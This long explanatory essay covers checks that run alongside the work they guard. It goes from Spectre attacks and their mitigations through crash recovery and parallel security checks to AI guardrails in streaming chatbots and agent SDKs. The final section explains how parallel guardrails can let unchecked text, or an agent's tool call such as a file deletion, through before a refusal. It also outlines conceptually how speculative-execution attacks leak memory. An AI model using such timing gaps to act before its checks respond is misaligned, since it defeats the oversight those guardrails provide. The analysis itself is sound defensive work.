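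Main memory is slow, so processors also keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories that store data in blocks of typically 64 or 128 bytes. Caching doesn't change the data a program reads, but it makes the read faster. By timing its own reads, a program can therefore learn something about which data another program on the same machine has used. Researchers had used such timing differences to attack encryption software for years before anyone combined them with speculation.

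### A read that never officially happened

Suppose a program stores 16 prices in a row, and someone else's password lies further along in the same memory. A user can ask for a price by its position in the list. Before reading it, the program runs a bounds check, which refuses any position beyond the sixteenth. Spectre variant 1 gets round this check while leaving it in place:

1. A request arrives for a position beyond the end of the list.
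2. The check needs the length of the list, which is still on its way from memory.
3. Earlier requests passed the check, so the predictor predicts that this one will too.
4. The processor reads the forbidden data, then uses its value to choose another memory location to read. The second read puts a copy of that location in the cache.
5. The length arrives, the check refuses the request, and the processor cancels both reads.
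6. The copy stays in the cache.

The second read matters because a cache reveals which locations a program has used but not what they contain. Which location the program reads here depends on the secret, so anyone who can work out which location is in the cache learns something about the secret.

The check ran on the right request, used the true length and gave the correct verdict. It met the conditions of coverage, identity and currency but not precedence, because the disclosure came before the verdict. The designers had treated the moment when the processor makes a result official as the commit point. Rollback restored the official state, meaning the registers and memory contents that the instruction set describes, but it did not undo changes to the cache, which lay outside that state.

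Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that this worked on real machines. They wrote a victim program with a secret in its memory, and a second program that read all of the victim's memory. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the browser running it, which is more worrying because browsers run code from any site a user visits. They confirmed the flaw on three generations of Intel processors, AMD's Ryzen, and ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Google's Project Zero had independently found some of the same problems.

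Kocher and colleagues described a second variant, in which the attacker makes the processor mispredict an indirect branch and briefly run a fragment of the victim's code that would not normally run at that point. Adding more bounds checks doesn't help, because the processor can jump past them. In a related flaw called Meltdown, instructions that Intel processors ran early bypassed the hardware's own permission check and read the kernel's memory.

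Earlier timing attacks revealed only data that a program was processing as intended, so programmers could concentrate on protecting encryption and other sensitive calculations. Spectre reveals data through calculations that should never have happened, so it threatens everything in a program's memory, including data the program isn't using.

### Why software can't finish the repair

Kocher and colleagues expected stopgaps for particular chips, but thought a sound solution would need new processor designs and instruction sets that specify what a processor may leak. (Researchers later attempted such a specification by proposing contracts between hardware and software.) A year later, Google engineers who had spent months trying to protect Chrome's JavaScript engine were more pessimistic, reporting in *Spectre is here to stay* that they knew of no software fix that covered every form of the problem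 (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019).

Their argument starts by distinguishing a processor's official state from its hidden state, which includes the contents of the caches and the predictor's records. Many hidden states correspond to the same official state. A cache is useful only because a program runs faster from some of those hidden states than from others. So any program that can measure time can learn something about the hidden state, even on a processor that gives correct results. On this account, optimisation itself causes the leak, so correcting faults in particular chips won't remove it.

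One response is to give untrusted programs a less precise clock. Mcilroy and colleagues showed that a program can amplify a small difference in time until even a coarse clock can measure it. For example, if a cached read is 100 nanoseconds faster than an uncached one, 10,000 repetitions add up to a difference of one millisecond.

"Spectre is here to stay" (2019) concluded that, in most programming languages with a timer, someone could write a procedure to read any memory in the program's address space, and it reported working examples in JavaScript and WebAssembly. Programming languages use bounds and type checks to keep one piece of code away from another's data. On processors that compute before a check is settled, those checks still prevent code from improperly changing the data, but no longer prevent it from reading the data.

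Some variants can be repaired individually, and Mcilroy and colleagues proved a repair for variant 1 correct within their model of a processor. But another variant involves no safety check that a programmer could strengthen. The processor predicts that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write and carries out the read first. If the prediction is wrong, it briefly works with an out-of-date value. Preventing this in software could mean delaying every vulnerable read in a program.

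Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the language to keep secrets and moved to process isolation, which runs code from different sites in separate processes with separate memory. Even if a script can read everything in its own process, it finds little data from other sites. Process isolation still relies on the hardware to keep processes apart, and the second variant of Spectre can cross that boundary. The argument against relying on the language applies to the processors and repairs known in 2019, so it doesn't prove that a better processor is impossible.

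### Fences and masks

A speculation fence is a broader version of the memory fence in the two-flag lock. It makes the processor finish earlier steps of every kind before it starts later ones. Placing a fence right after a bounds check restores the intended order, because the guarded read can't start until the check has finished.

Oleksenko, Trach and colleagues (2018), in *You Shall Not Bypass*, measured the slowdown when a compiler adds a fence after every conditional branch. Their benchmark programs took 440% longer on average, so a ten-second job would take 54 seconds. The processor completed about 0.5 instructions per cycle, compared with 2.3 before. Programmers can instead add fences only where an attack looks possible, as Intel recommends. This avoids most of the slowdown, but it fully protects the program only if somebody finds every dangerous branch.

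Masking delays less of the program. After the check, the program calculates a mask, a number whose bits are all ones if the check passed and all zeros if it failed. It calculates the mask without a branch, so the processor has nothing to predict. The program then combines the mask with the data it has read, so any step that uses the data has to wait for the mask and receives only zeros if the check failed. Mcilroy and colleagues describe a version that masks the position in the list instead, so that a forbidden position becomes position zero, which is inside the list.

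Arithmetic that doesn't use the protected data can continue in the meantime. Oleksenko and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 60% for methods of this kind, so the ten-second job would take 16 seconds. They also tried a simpler method that waits for the two numbers being compared to arrive, but not for the comparison itself. This usually works, but they warn that it gives no strict guarantee, because the processor may still run the comparison after the read.

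These figures, published in 2018, are for programs with protection throughout, running on one Intel machine. Few people would want all their software slowed this much, but a program that needs only a few fences or masks may lose very little speed.

### A label that arrived late

Fences and masks protect a program's own checks, but the second variant needs a defence that stops one program's history from influencing predictions made for another, especially the kernel. Recent Intel processors do this in hardware by labelling each prediction with its privilege level, so predictions from an ordinary program should not influence the kernel.

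Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that the labels could be wrong. The predictor processes finished branches and privilege changes asynchronously, so that the rest of the processor doesn't have to wait. If the processor switches from an ordinary program to the kernel before the predictor has finished an update, a prediction from the program can get the kernel's label. The researchers used this to read arbitrary kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems, across six generations of Intel processors. On one processor they read 5.6 kibibytes a second, a rate at which a gibibyte would take a little over two days.

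They also found two related faults. One crossed the boundary between a virtual machine and its host software, and the other bypassed an instruction for discarding old predictions. In all three cases, asynchronous updating, itself an optimisation, undermined a defence that was needed only because of an earlier optimisation.

Intel issued a fix in microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can update after selling a chip. The ETH team tested it on an Alder Lake processor and confirmed that it stopped their methods of detecting the flaw. In a passage quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, the team reported that the fix reduced performance by up to 2.7%. Software alternatives reduced performance by between 1.6% and 8.3%, depending on the processor.

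Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) states that results on standard benchmarks stayed within normal run-to-run variation. It adds that tests made up of rapid, repeated system calls don't represent real work. This is compatible with the ETH figure, which is the largest slowdown the team saw, because Intel describes typical programs and gives no numbers. A 1% slowdown could fall within that variation on a desktop computer, but a company with 100,000 servers would need about 1,000 more to do the same work.

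### A gap of two instructions

Other defences clean the predictor instead of labelling its contents. Some do this once, when the processor enters the kernel, and others do it immediately before each risky branch. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, August 2026) points out that both kinds leave a gap between cleaning the predictor and using it, and work only if nothing hostile happens in that gap. The name stands for "time of neutralisation to time of use", by analogy with TOCTOU.

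AMD's defence for returns, Safe RET, has the shortest gap between the protective step and the instruction it protects. AMD introduced it in response to Inception, a 2023 attack that planted false destinations in the processor's list of return addresses. Safe RET puts a harmless destination at the top of that list just before every return in the kernel, so a wrong prediction leads nowhere useful to an attacker. On the older Zen 2 processors, only two instructions separate this step from the return.

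Trujillo and Yan, both at MIT, exploited the gap with interrupts. An interrupt makes a processor pause its work and run a short piece of kernel code called a handler. Handlers can run at almost any moment, and Linux lets ordinary programs set timers that trigger them. If an interrupt arrives in the gap, the handler's own branches change the predictor after the defence has cleaned it. The kernel then resumes and uses the predictor without cleaning it again.

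A gap of two instructions is hard to hit by chance, but the researchers could slow the processor at that point and try repeatedly. On Zen 2, between 5% and 12% of their interrupts landed in the gap. Borisov and colleagues had won their file races similarly, by making the victim wait.

The researchers then tested whether an interrupt could cause a wrong prediction in kernel code, with all of Linux's default protections switched on:

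| Processor | Defence | Attempts that caused a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET, before each return | 0.75% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware isolation of branch history | 0.22% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software loop that clears branch history on entry to the kernel | 0.037% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET, before each return | 0% |

These tests used code that the researchers had added to the kernel, and for the Intel processors that code included a deliberately long gap. A leak also requires more than a wrong prediction. Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack only on Zen 2, where it read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. That is roughly a thousandth of the speed of Branch Privilege Injection, but in five of ten attempts they still found the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords, after an average search of 18 minutes. They think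 a complete attack on Intel is possible too, because earlier work found suitable fragments of code in the kernel, but they didn't demonstrate one.

The Intel results also varied between generations. Raptor Lake, an older design, has a defence with the same name as Arrow Lake's, but the researchers saw no wrong predictions on it. They suspect that Intel built the defence differently in the two chips, which a customer couldn't tell from the name alone.

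AMD repaired the flaw in a Linux kernel change dated 2 June and written by two of its engineers, according to The Hacker News (2026). If an interrupt arrives in the gap, the kernel now adjusts its records as though the safe return had already finished, so it never runs the exposed return afterwards.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), published on 6 August, lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to how Linux implements the defence. It states that the researcher demonstrated the behaviour on Zen 1 and Zen 2, but the research paper reports AMD tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4. The bulletin doesn't identify the fix or the kernel versions that include it, so an administrator couldn't use it to tell whether a machine was safe.

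Intel gave the researchers a discretionary bonus but decided against new measures. In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel classes the behaviour with earlier attacks on branch history, and says that existing guidance addresses them and that it has seen no complete attack on its processors in the real world. Arm took a similar position. Intel is right that nobody has published a leak from one of its chips by this method. Its claim about the guidance is weaker because, as Trujillo and Yan point out, the guidance doesn't mention interrupts, and the wrong predictions occurred with Linux's default protections on.

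Intel's processors would also be harder to repair. On AMD's chips, the kernel can clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends. This may backfire on Intel's chips, according to MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, because the attack there depends on the interrupt leaving the predictor in a consistent state, and the standard cleaning routine would make that state more consistent. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help. Blocking interrupts from kernel entry until the processor reaches a risky branch would close the gap on any processor, but would make the computer respond too slowly to be practical.

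### Protecting only the programs that look suspicious

Cloudflare runs small programs, called Workers, for its customers on servers around the world. Tens of thousands of customers can share one operating-system process, and the JavaScript engine keeps their data apart. Sharing a process lets each program start quickly and uses the servers efficiently. Chrome's developers abandoned this arrangement because of Spectre.

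Cloudflare kept running multiple Workers programs in one process and added other protections. The programs can't run several threads or share memory, and their clocks don't advance while they compute. In 2021 the company assessed the remaining risk from Spectre and introduced a defence called Dynamic Process Isolation. It monitors the processor's internal counters and moves a program into its own process if it behaves like a Spectre attack, while the others continue to share one. An earlier attack on Workers had leaked only 120 bits an hour, so there seemed to be plenty of time to detect an attacker.

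In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe how Cloudflare retested this defence in 2024 and early 2025 with newer techniques. Using their own Workers as both attacker and victim on Cloudflare's live servers, they leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with more than 99% accuracy. At that rate, a 256-bit cryptographic key would leak in about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours.

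Dynamic Process Isolation failed to stop the attack because it moved a suspicious program only after the current run had ended, and a program could keep one run going for hours. Its detector also measured wrong predictions relative to another kind of processor activity, which network traffic increases. The attack used a lot of network traffic, so its ratio of wrong predictions looked normal.

The second reason is a failure of coverage. Only programs flagged as suspicious received the strong protection, so any that the detector missed went without it. The delay is a failure of precedence. Even with a perfect detector, the secret would have leaked before the program moved.

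Cloudflare made three changes. Since September 2025 it has used memory protection keys, a hardware feature that divides a process's memory into separate areas and blocks reads made with the wrong key. The keys apply to programs whether or not they look suspicious, but the hardware supports a limited number of areas and a process may contain thousands of programs. Cloudflare also adopted a sandbox in the JavaScript engine that removes many of the raw memory addresses the attack had misused. Finally, it changed the detector to handle programs that run for a long time or use the network heavily. Schwarzl and Pedersen don't present the sandbox or the keys as a complete defence against Spectre.

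They found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't explain how they searched, and the detector in use for most of that time would have missed an attack like theirs.

### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Some people think that defences against Spectre now slow systems down too much for the risk they remove. In 2025 Canonical, which develops the Linux distribution Ubuntu, decided to drop one set of them from Intel's Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculations. According to the statement reproduced in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025), Canonical and Intel's security teams agreed that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, and the runtime would warn anyone using a kernel without the necessary protections. The runtime's own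 protections therefore no longer offered "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff".

Removing it made some work up to 20% faster. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs* explains that the gain applies only to Linux programs that use the programming interfaces OpenCL or Level Zero, and no game uses either. Ubuntu kept its protections in the kernel, although the title of Schneier's post suggests a broader change.

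Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* says the protections overlap because new ones were added for each new threat. Intel's downloadable version of the runtime already left them out, and nobody knew of an attack on graphics processors that they would have stopped. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, agreed with the decision to disable them. He argued that Spectre attacks are hard to get working and rarely yield useful data, and that attackers have much easier methods.

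LinuxSecurity's *The Security vs. Speed Dilemma* was more cautious. Redundant layers are useful because one may fail, and a machine with an old or modified kernel may lack the other layer. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the decision assumes researchers have already found all the important attacks of this type, although they had been finding new ones for years.

The next year gave that objection some support. Canonical had relied on the kernel's protections, and TONTOU got past one of them. But TONTOU attacks the main processor, and nothing suggests that the discarded graphics protections would have stopped it. Intel also said in May 2025 that it knew of no real-world use of any attack in this family. Such attacks are hard to detect, so this is weaker evidence than a similar statement about ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. It is still reasonable to ask how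 much security the graphics protections provided in return for a 20% loss of speed.

Whether to keep the protections on depends mostly on who can run code on the machine, because all these attacks need the attacker's program to run on the victim's processor. An attacker who can already run a program on a workstation used only for its owner's calculations can usually steal the data by simpler means. One reader of Schneier's blog had switched off the protections on computers that never connect to the internet, for a gain in performance of up to 30%, but kept them on the laptop used for browsing. Cloud servers routinely run strangers' programs, and the barrier between customers may be all that protects their data.

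A distribution's default applies to both kinds of machine. Canonical made its choice openly and gave its reasons, unlike some database vendors with their flush settings. But LinuxSecurity expected restoring the protections to take some tinkering, so the extra work falls to the operators of shared machines, who have the most reason to want those protections.

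## Starting early but holding back the effects

A speculation fence protects a check by making the processor wait for the result, but waiting isn't always necessary. A system can start the guarded work before the check finishes, as long as it holds back every effect until then and can undo or discard the work if the check fails.

Running a check at the same time as the work, instead of before it, reduces the total time from the sum of the two to the longer of the two. With a 100-millisecond check and 400 milliseconds of work, the total falls from 500 milliseconds to 400. Overlapping one check with one piece of work can at most halve the total, when both take equally long. Larger gains are possible if the system can also run several checks at once or let many actions share one slow step.

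### The output commit problem

A system that can recover from crashes saves copies of its state and returns to one of them after a failure, but it can't undo what Gray called "real" actions, such as paying out cash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that before releasing any output, the system must therefore make sure that no later failure can erase the state that produced it. Crash-recovery researchers call this the output commit problem.

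In 1985 Strom and Yemini, two researchers at IBM, published a method called optimistic recovery. A cautious system saves each incoming message to disk before acting on it. Under optimistic recovery, a machine acts on the message at once and saves it in the background. Every message carries a note of the earlier messages it depends on, and the system compares this note with a record of what each machine has saved. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, has an example with two machines and a printer, which works roughly like this:

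1. Machine 1 receives its sixth message and, while working on it, sends a message to machine 2.
2. Machine 2 receives this as its third message and, while working on it, produces a page for the printer.
3. The page depends on the first six messages at machine 1 and the first three at machine 2, or (6, 3) for short.
4. Machine 2 has saved three messages, but machine 1 has saved only five. The record stands at (5, 3), so the system holds the page.
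5. Machine 1 saves its sixth message. The record reaches (6, 3), and the page goes to the printer.

If machine 1 crashes before the last step, it loses its sixth message. Machine 2 then undoes the work that depended on that message, and the printer never receives the page.

This system waits for data to reach a disk rather than for a check's verdict, but it releases output by the same rule.

### Waiting for the disk without stopping the program

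A file system in synchronous mode makes a program wait until each write is on disk. In asynchronous mode the program continues at once, and a crash can erase data that the program has already reported as saved. In *Rethink the Sync*, Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) proposed a third mode, external synchrony. They argued that the guarantee that data is on disk matters to whoever receives the program's output, such as a user or another computer. Nobody outside can tell if the program continues slightly before the write is on disk.

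Their version for Linux, called xsyncfs, works as follows:

1. A program writes to a file. The operating system accepts the data, lets the program continue, and marks it as depending on that write.
2. If the program sends anything to the screen or the network, the operating system keeps it in a buffer.
3. If the program passes data to another program on the same computer, the second program inherits the mark.
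4. When the file data reaches the disk, the operating system removes the marks and releases the output.

The design needs no rollback, because a crash wipes out the program's memory and the buffered output together.

xsyncfs also uses the buffer to time its writes. If no output is waiting, it collects changes for up to five seconds and stores them together for efficiency. Once output is waiting, it starts writing immediately.

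Nightingale and colleagues compared xsyncfs with the ordinary modes of ext3, a standard Linux file system. Ordinary synchronous mode waits only until data reaches the disk drive's cache, which loses its contents in a power failure. Write barriers, commands to empty that cache, remove this risk but take much longer. The table gives each mode's speed relative to xsyncfs.

| Mode | Safe in a power failure | Handling many small files | Building a large program | Serving web pages |
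|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | No | At most 7% faster | At most 3% faster | At most 8% faster |
| Synchronous | No | Over 10 times slower | 46% slower | 6% faster |
| Synchronous with write barriers | Yes | Over 100 times slower | Over 11 times slower | About 7% slower |

xsyncfs took about 9 seconds on the small-file test, so the safe conventional mode needed more than 14 minutes. These ratios come from a single spinning disk of the time and would be different on a modern drive.

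The web server gained least because it wrote little data, so waiting for the disk had slowed it less, and because each reply to a client is an output that xsyncfs may have to hold. The average request took at most 33 milliseconds longer than in asynchronous mode, which is below the roughly 50 milliseconds at which people notice a delay.

To test the guarantee, the team had a computer send a message to a second machine after every write, then cut the first computer's power. Without write barriers, ext3 lost data from writes already reported to the second machine. In one trial it also damaged its own records so badly that the computer could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. The team reports that xsyncfs met the guarantee.

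### Many transactions, one write

Part of this speed comes from group commit, an older technique. *Varieties of Concurrency Control in IMS/VS Fast Path* (Gawlick and Kinkade, 1985) describes its use in a database system for businesses that process very large numbers of transactions.

The database puts finished transactions in a queue, saves the whole queue to disk in a single write, and only then confirms them, so every client can still rely on a confirmed transaction being on disk. CedarDB (2024), a database company, measured about 500 microseconds for a durable write to a solid-state drive, which limits a program that waits after every insertion to about 2,000 insertions a second. If 100 transactions share each write, and the write takes no longer, the limit rises to 200,000 a second.

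The drawback is that some transactions wait for others. The Build's *all your gucs in a row commitdelay and commitsiblings* explains that PostgreSQL groups transactions even without a deliberate pause, since those that become ready during one flush queue up and share a flush. An administrator can add a pause of up to a tenth of a second so that more can join.

This setting is easy to confuse with asynchronous commit, the name PostgreSQL uses for confirming before the flush. Albe (2025), who teaches PostgreSQL users, finds its speed gain easy to demonstrate but considers the possible losses unacceptable for many applications.

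*Moving on From Group Commit* (Nguyen, Alhomssi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods, including group commit, don't get both high throughput and short delays from fast solid-state drives, and proposed a replacement.

A database also can't group two transactions from one client if the client waits for the first confirmation before sending the second. Xsyncfs makes this possible when the client runs on the same computer, because a confirmation that stays inside the computer doesn't count as output. In tests with MySQL, xsyncfs tripled throughput for a single client compared with a conventional setup with write barriers. The advantage fell to 22% with 20 clients and disappeared at 32, when MySQL had enough transactions to group them well by itself.

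### Security checks on other cores

A disk write almost always succeeds, but a security check may refuse, and the system then has to undo what the program has done. In *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (2008), Nightingale, Peek and colleagues describe Speck, a system for checks so thorough that they can slow a program tenfold or more. For checks that need to follow the program's every step, it works like this:

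1. Speck divides the program's run into stretches of 25 to 50 milliseconds. At the start of each, it makes a copy of the program on another processor core.
2. The original program continues without checks. Speck records what it receives from the operating system, such as the contents of files, and holds back its output.
3. The copy repeats the same stretch from the recorded data, with the security checks switched on.
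4. If the checks pass, the operating system releases the output from that stretch.
5. If a check fails, the operating system ends the program and returns every file and other program that depended on it to an earlier state.

The recording ensures that the copy checks the same run the program performed. If the copy read a file again, the contents might have changed, and the check would then approve a run that never happened. When a check fails, Speck discards all output from the stretch of execution being checked, including any that the program produced before the attack began. An ordinary check would have let that earlier output through, so Speck is slightly stricter.

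The original program runs ahead, so Speck can start checking later stretches before it has finished with earlier ones. The team tried three checks on a four-core and an eight-core computer:

| Check | What it looks for | Speed-up, four cores | Speed-up, eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory scan | A particular secret appearing in the program's memory | 4 times | 7.5 times |
| Virus scan | Viruses in files that the program has just written | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
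| Taint analysis | Untrusted data controlling what the program does next | 1.6 times | 2 times |

Memory scans don't depend on each other, so almost every extra core helped. Taint analysis follows untrusted data from one instruction to the next, so part of the work has to run in order. The virus scanner's speed rose and fell as the team added cores on the larger machine, perhaps because the cores were competing for memory access.

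These speed-ups are relative to the same check run in the ordinary way. A checked program can still be much slower than an unchecked one. On eight cores, a video player under taint analysis decoded fewer than 10 frames a second, compared with 175 without the check.

The speculation software didn't run on the eight-core computer, so the tests there didn't hold back output or allow rollback. On the four-core machine, the team ran every test with and without the software and confirmed that it added little overhead. The four-core figures are therefore better evidence for the complete design. All the tests measured speed, so they provide little evidence of how well rollback would work during a real attack.

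Ainsworth and Jones (2020), in *The Guardian Council*, later proposed dedicated hardware for running many kinds of security check in parallel.

### What the method requires

A system can hold back its effects only if its designers have listed every way those effects can get out. Such a list is practical for an operating system, because programs must go through it to reach a screen, disk or network. Both xsyncfs and Speck also have a safe default for system calls whose consequences they can't track. xsyncfs makes the program wait until its earlier writes are on disk, and Speck makes it wait until its earlier checks have passed. A call that the designers overlooked then delays the program but doesn't release anything early.

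Memory shared between programs is harder to track because the operating system doesn't handle each read and write. xsyncfs therefore treats any program that can read or write shared memory as if it were always doing so. This makes some programs wait for data they never used, but it misses no dependencies. Processors vulnerable to Spectre did not hold back changes to the cache, because their designers had not counted it as an output channel.

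Buffers also need a size limit and a rule for what happens when they are full. If a program produces 10 megabytes of output a second and a check takes 30 seconds, the system has to hold 300 megabytes. A system with less space must pause the program until the check finishes. If it instead releases the oldest output to make room, it fails open. The same applies to a service that buffers an AI model's answer while a guardrail checks it.

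Third, rollback must work, at least where the check can refuse the program. The system must record the earlier state of everything the unchecked program has touched, including other programs that have read its files. It must also protect those records, since the unchecked program may already be under an attacker's control. Speck relies on the kernel for this and lets unchecked programs make only certain system calls to certain devices.

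Rollback and replay also limit which programs a system can handle. Speck doesn't support programs whose threads share memory across several cores, because recording the order of every access could be prohibitively slow. Xsyncfs never rolls a program back, so if the disk fails completely after the program has moved on, the program can no longer respond to the error at the point where it happened. Nightingale and colleagues considered saving the program's state before each change to solve this, but rejected the idea as too slow and complicated.

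### When the work needs a reply

Starting early saves no time if the job first needs data from an outside system. Suppose the 400-millisecond job begins by requesting a price from another company's server. The request is itself an output, so it has to wait for the 100-millisecond check, and the job takes 500 milliseconds again. If the job makes ten requests, each based on the previous response and each needing its own check, it has to wait ten times.

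Even an acknowledgement that a message has arrived is an output. In their patent, Strom and Yemini warn that holding acknowledgements back can cause delays and timeouts. For devices that can cooperate, they suggest sending two acknowledgements. The first confirms that the message has arrived, and the second tells the sender it no longer has to keep a copy in case of a crash.

The patent also describes how the system can release uncommitted messages early to a database that has agreed to start work on them and wait for a final signal. If the signal is "abort", the database undoes its work, so in effect it joins the part of the system that can roll back.

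Starting early but holding back the effects works only if the receiver can undo the work and can be trusted to do so. A company can arrange that with its own database, but not with a stranger who has received a secret. Zoom's waiting room relied in this way on an app running on the visitor's own device.

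## AI guardrails that run alongside generation

Chatbots usually show users an answer a few words at a time, so a designer who wants to check text before users see it has to decide how much to hold back and for how long. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one based on the request and the tokens so far. Streaming means sending each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. Without streaming, a user waiting for a 400-token answer from a model that writes 80 tokens a second sees nothing for more than five seconds. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes streaming as essential to modern applications because how fast they feel depends heavily on the time to the first token.

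A guardrail is a classifier or rule that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. Input guardrails check the user's request, output guardrails check the model's answer, and tool guardrails check the calls an AI agent makes to tools such as a file system or a payment service. A tool guardrail can also check what a tool returns. By then the tool has run, so the guardrail can keep the result from the model but can't reverse the tool's effects. Many guardrails are language models, and a check can take hundreds of milliseconds.

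### One request, three timings

Suppose an input guardrail takes 600 milliseconds to check a request. The main model takes 400 milliseconds to produce its first token and then writes 80 tokens a second. The designer has three options:

- A blocking check finishes before the model starts. The user sees the first text after 600 + 400 = 1,000 milliseconds.
- A parallel check with held output starts at the same moment as the model, and the system keeps the tokens in a buffer until the verdict arrives. After 600 milliseconds it releases the 16 tokens written so far and streams the rest.
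- A parallel check without holding also starts with the model, but each token goes straight to the user, who sees the first text after 400 milliseconds. If the guardrail then refuses the request, the user has already received 0.2 × 80 = 16 tokens.

Now suppose the model responds to the request by calling a tool that deletes a file. The call is eight tokens long, so the model finishes writing it about 500 milliseconds after the request arrives.

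| Design | First text | Tokens seen before a refusal | Earliest tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | 1,000 ms | 0 | 1,100 ms |
| Parallel check, text and tool calls held | 600 ms | 0 | 600 ms |
| Parallel check, only text held | 600 ms | 0 | 500 ms |
| Parallel check, nothing held | 400 ms | 16 | 500 ms |

The rule for releasing output applies to tool calls as well as text. If the system doesn't hold tool calls until the guardrail finishes its check, a call can delete a file 100 milliseconds before the guardrail blocks the request, even if the user never sees any of the answer.

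Most of the speed comes from starting early. Replacing the blocking check with a parallel check that holds everything saves 400 milliseconds and exposes nothing. Giving up the hold saves another 200 milliseconds but gives up precedence. (Any parallel check wastes the model's work on refused requests, which matters little if refusals are rare.)

A slower guardrail lets more unchecked output reach the user. If the guardrail always finished within 400 milliseconds, before the model's first token, holding the output would add no delay. But if the server is busy and the check takes three seconds, a system that doesn't hold output sends 2.6 seconds × 80 tokens per second = 208 tokens before the check finishes.

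### The default in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building AI agents, runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default. In March 2025, a user of the library pointed out in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) that the agent might act before the guardrail refused. For example, an agent with access to a file system might delete files before a guardrail against deletion could stop it. rach submitted a change that would make the agent wait for the guardrail.

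A maintainer closed the proposal because the behaviour was intended and documented, and suggested that developers who wanted the check first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why it worked this way, the maintainer cited latency. If the guardrail passes the request, the agent has already made progress.

In October 2025 a change to the library added a blocking option. A reviewer noticed that in an early version the agent's first turn still ran when the agent was streaming its output. RVV-karma, a contributor, documented the option as a way to reduce costs and prevent race conditions.

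The default is still to run the guardrail in parallel with the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may then have already used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail refuses. It recommends blocking mode, in which the guardrail finishes before the model starts, to developers who prioritise safety and cost over latency. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends parallel mode when low latency matters more than "avoiding speculative work". That phrase describes wasted tokens, which the system can discard, better than it describes tool actions such as deleting a file, which may be impossible to undo.

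The first code example in each of these two documents sets the guardrail to blocking mode, so developers who copy it get the safer behaviour. Those who write a guardrail from scratch and omit the setting get parallel mode.

OpenAI has another library, Guardrails, with the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, Guardrails normally shows no output until every check has finished. If the developer turns on streaming, the input checks still run before the model's answer, and only the output checks run alongside it. A request that fails an input check produces no text, but a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request may appear briefly.

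### Filters for streamed answers

An output guardrail can only check text the model has already written. With the timings above, if the system waited for a whole 400-token answer and then checked it, the user would see no text for about six seconds. Vendors shorten this wait by checking the answer in pieces, and they let the developer choose whether the user receives each piece before or after its check.

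Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service normally checks text before the user receives it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that the service collects text in a buffer, runs its filters and releases each chunk that passes. A developer with the right permissions can switch to an asynchronous filter, which sends every token immediately and checks the text later. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, which is about 170 English words, or roughly three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and a single filter result covers characters 65 to 1,056.

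The asynchronous filter also returns a field, `check_offset`, that shows how much of the text it has checked. An application could display text only up to that point, so the check would still run in parallel with generation but unchecked text would be held back. Microsoft suggests using the field to track progress and strongly recommends that applications act on the filter's messages, for example by removing text the user has already seen.

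A developer may choose the asynchronous filter without thinking about safety. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, lists it among user-reported fixes for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. The entry gives the menu settings but doesn't warn about unfiltered text. The same page also suggests a function that smooths the stream, which can make the text appear steadily while the default filter stays on.

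Amazon's Bedrock service offers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. The default synchronous mode scans each chunk before sending it, while the asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if it finds a problem. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking, which replaces sensitive information such as a phone number with a placeholder, and it couldn't mask reliably because the information may already have been sent. Developers choose the mode by setting one field to `sync` or `async`. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*, the reference entry for that field, links to the page explaining the modes but doesn't repeat its warning.

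NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks the complete answer before releasing it unless the developer turns on streaming. With streaming on, the toolkit by default sends text before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens. The toolkit includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk with the next one so that it can check sentences that span both. NVIDIA warns that 128-token chunks reduce delay but may cause the toolkit to miss violations spread across several chunks.

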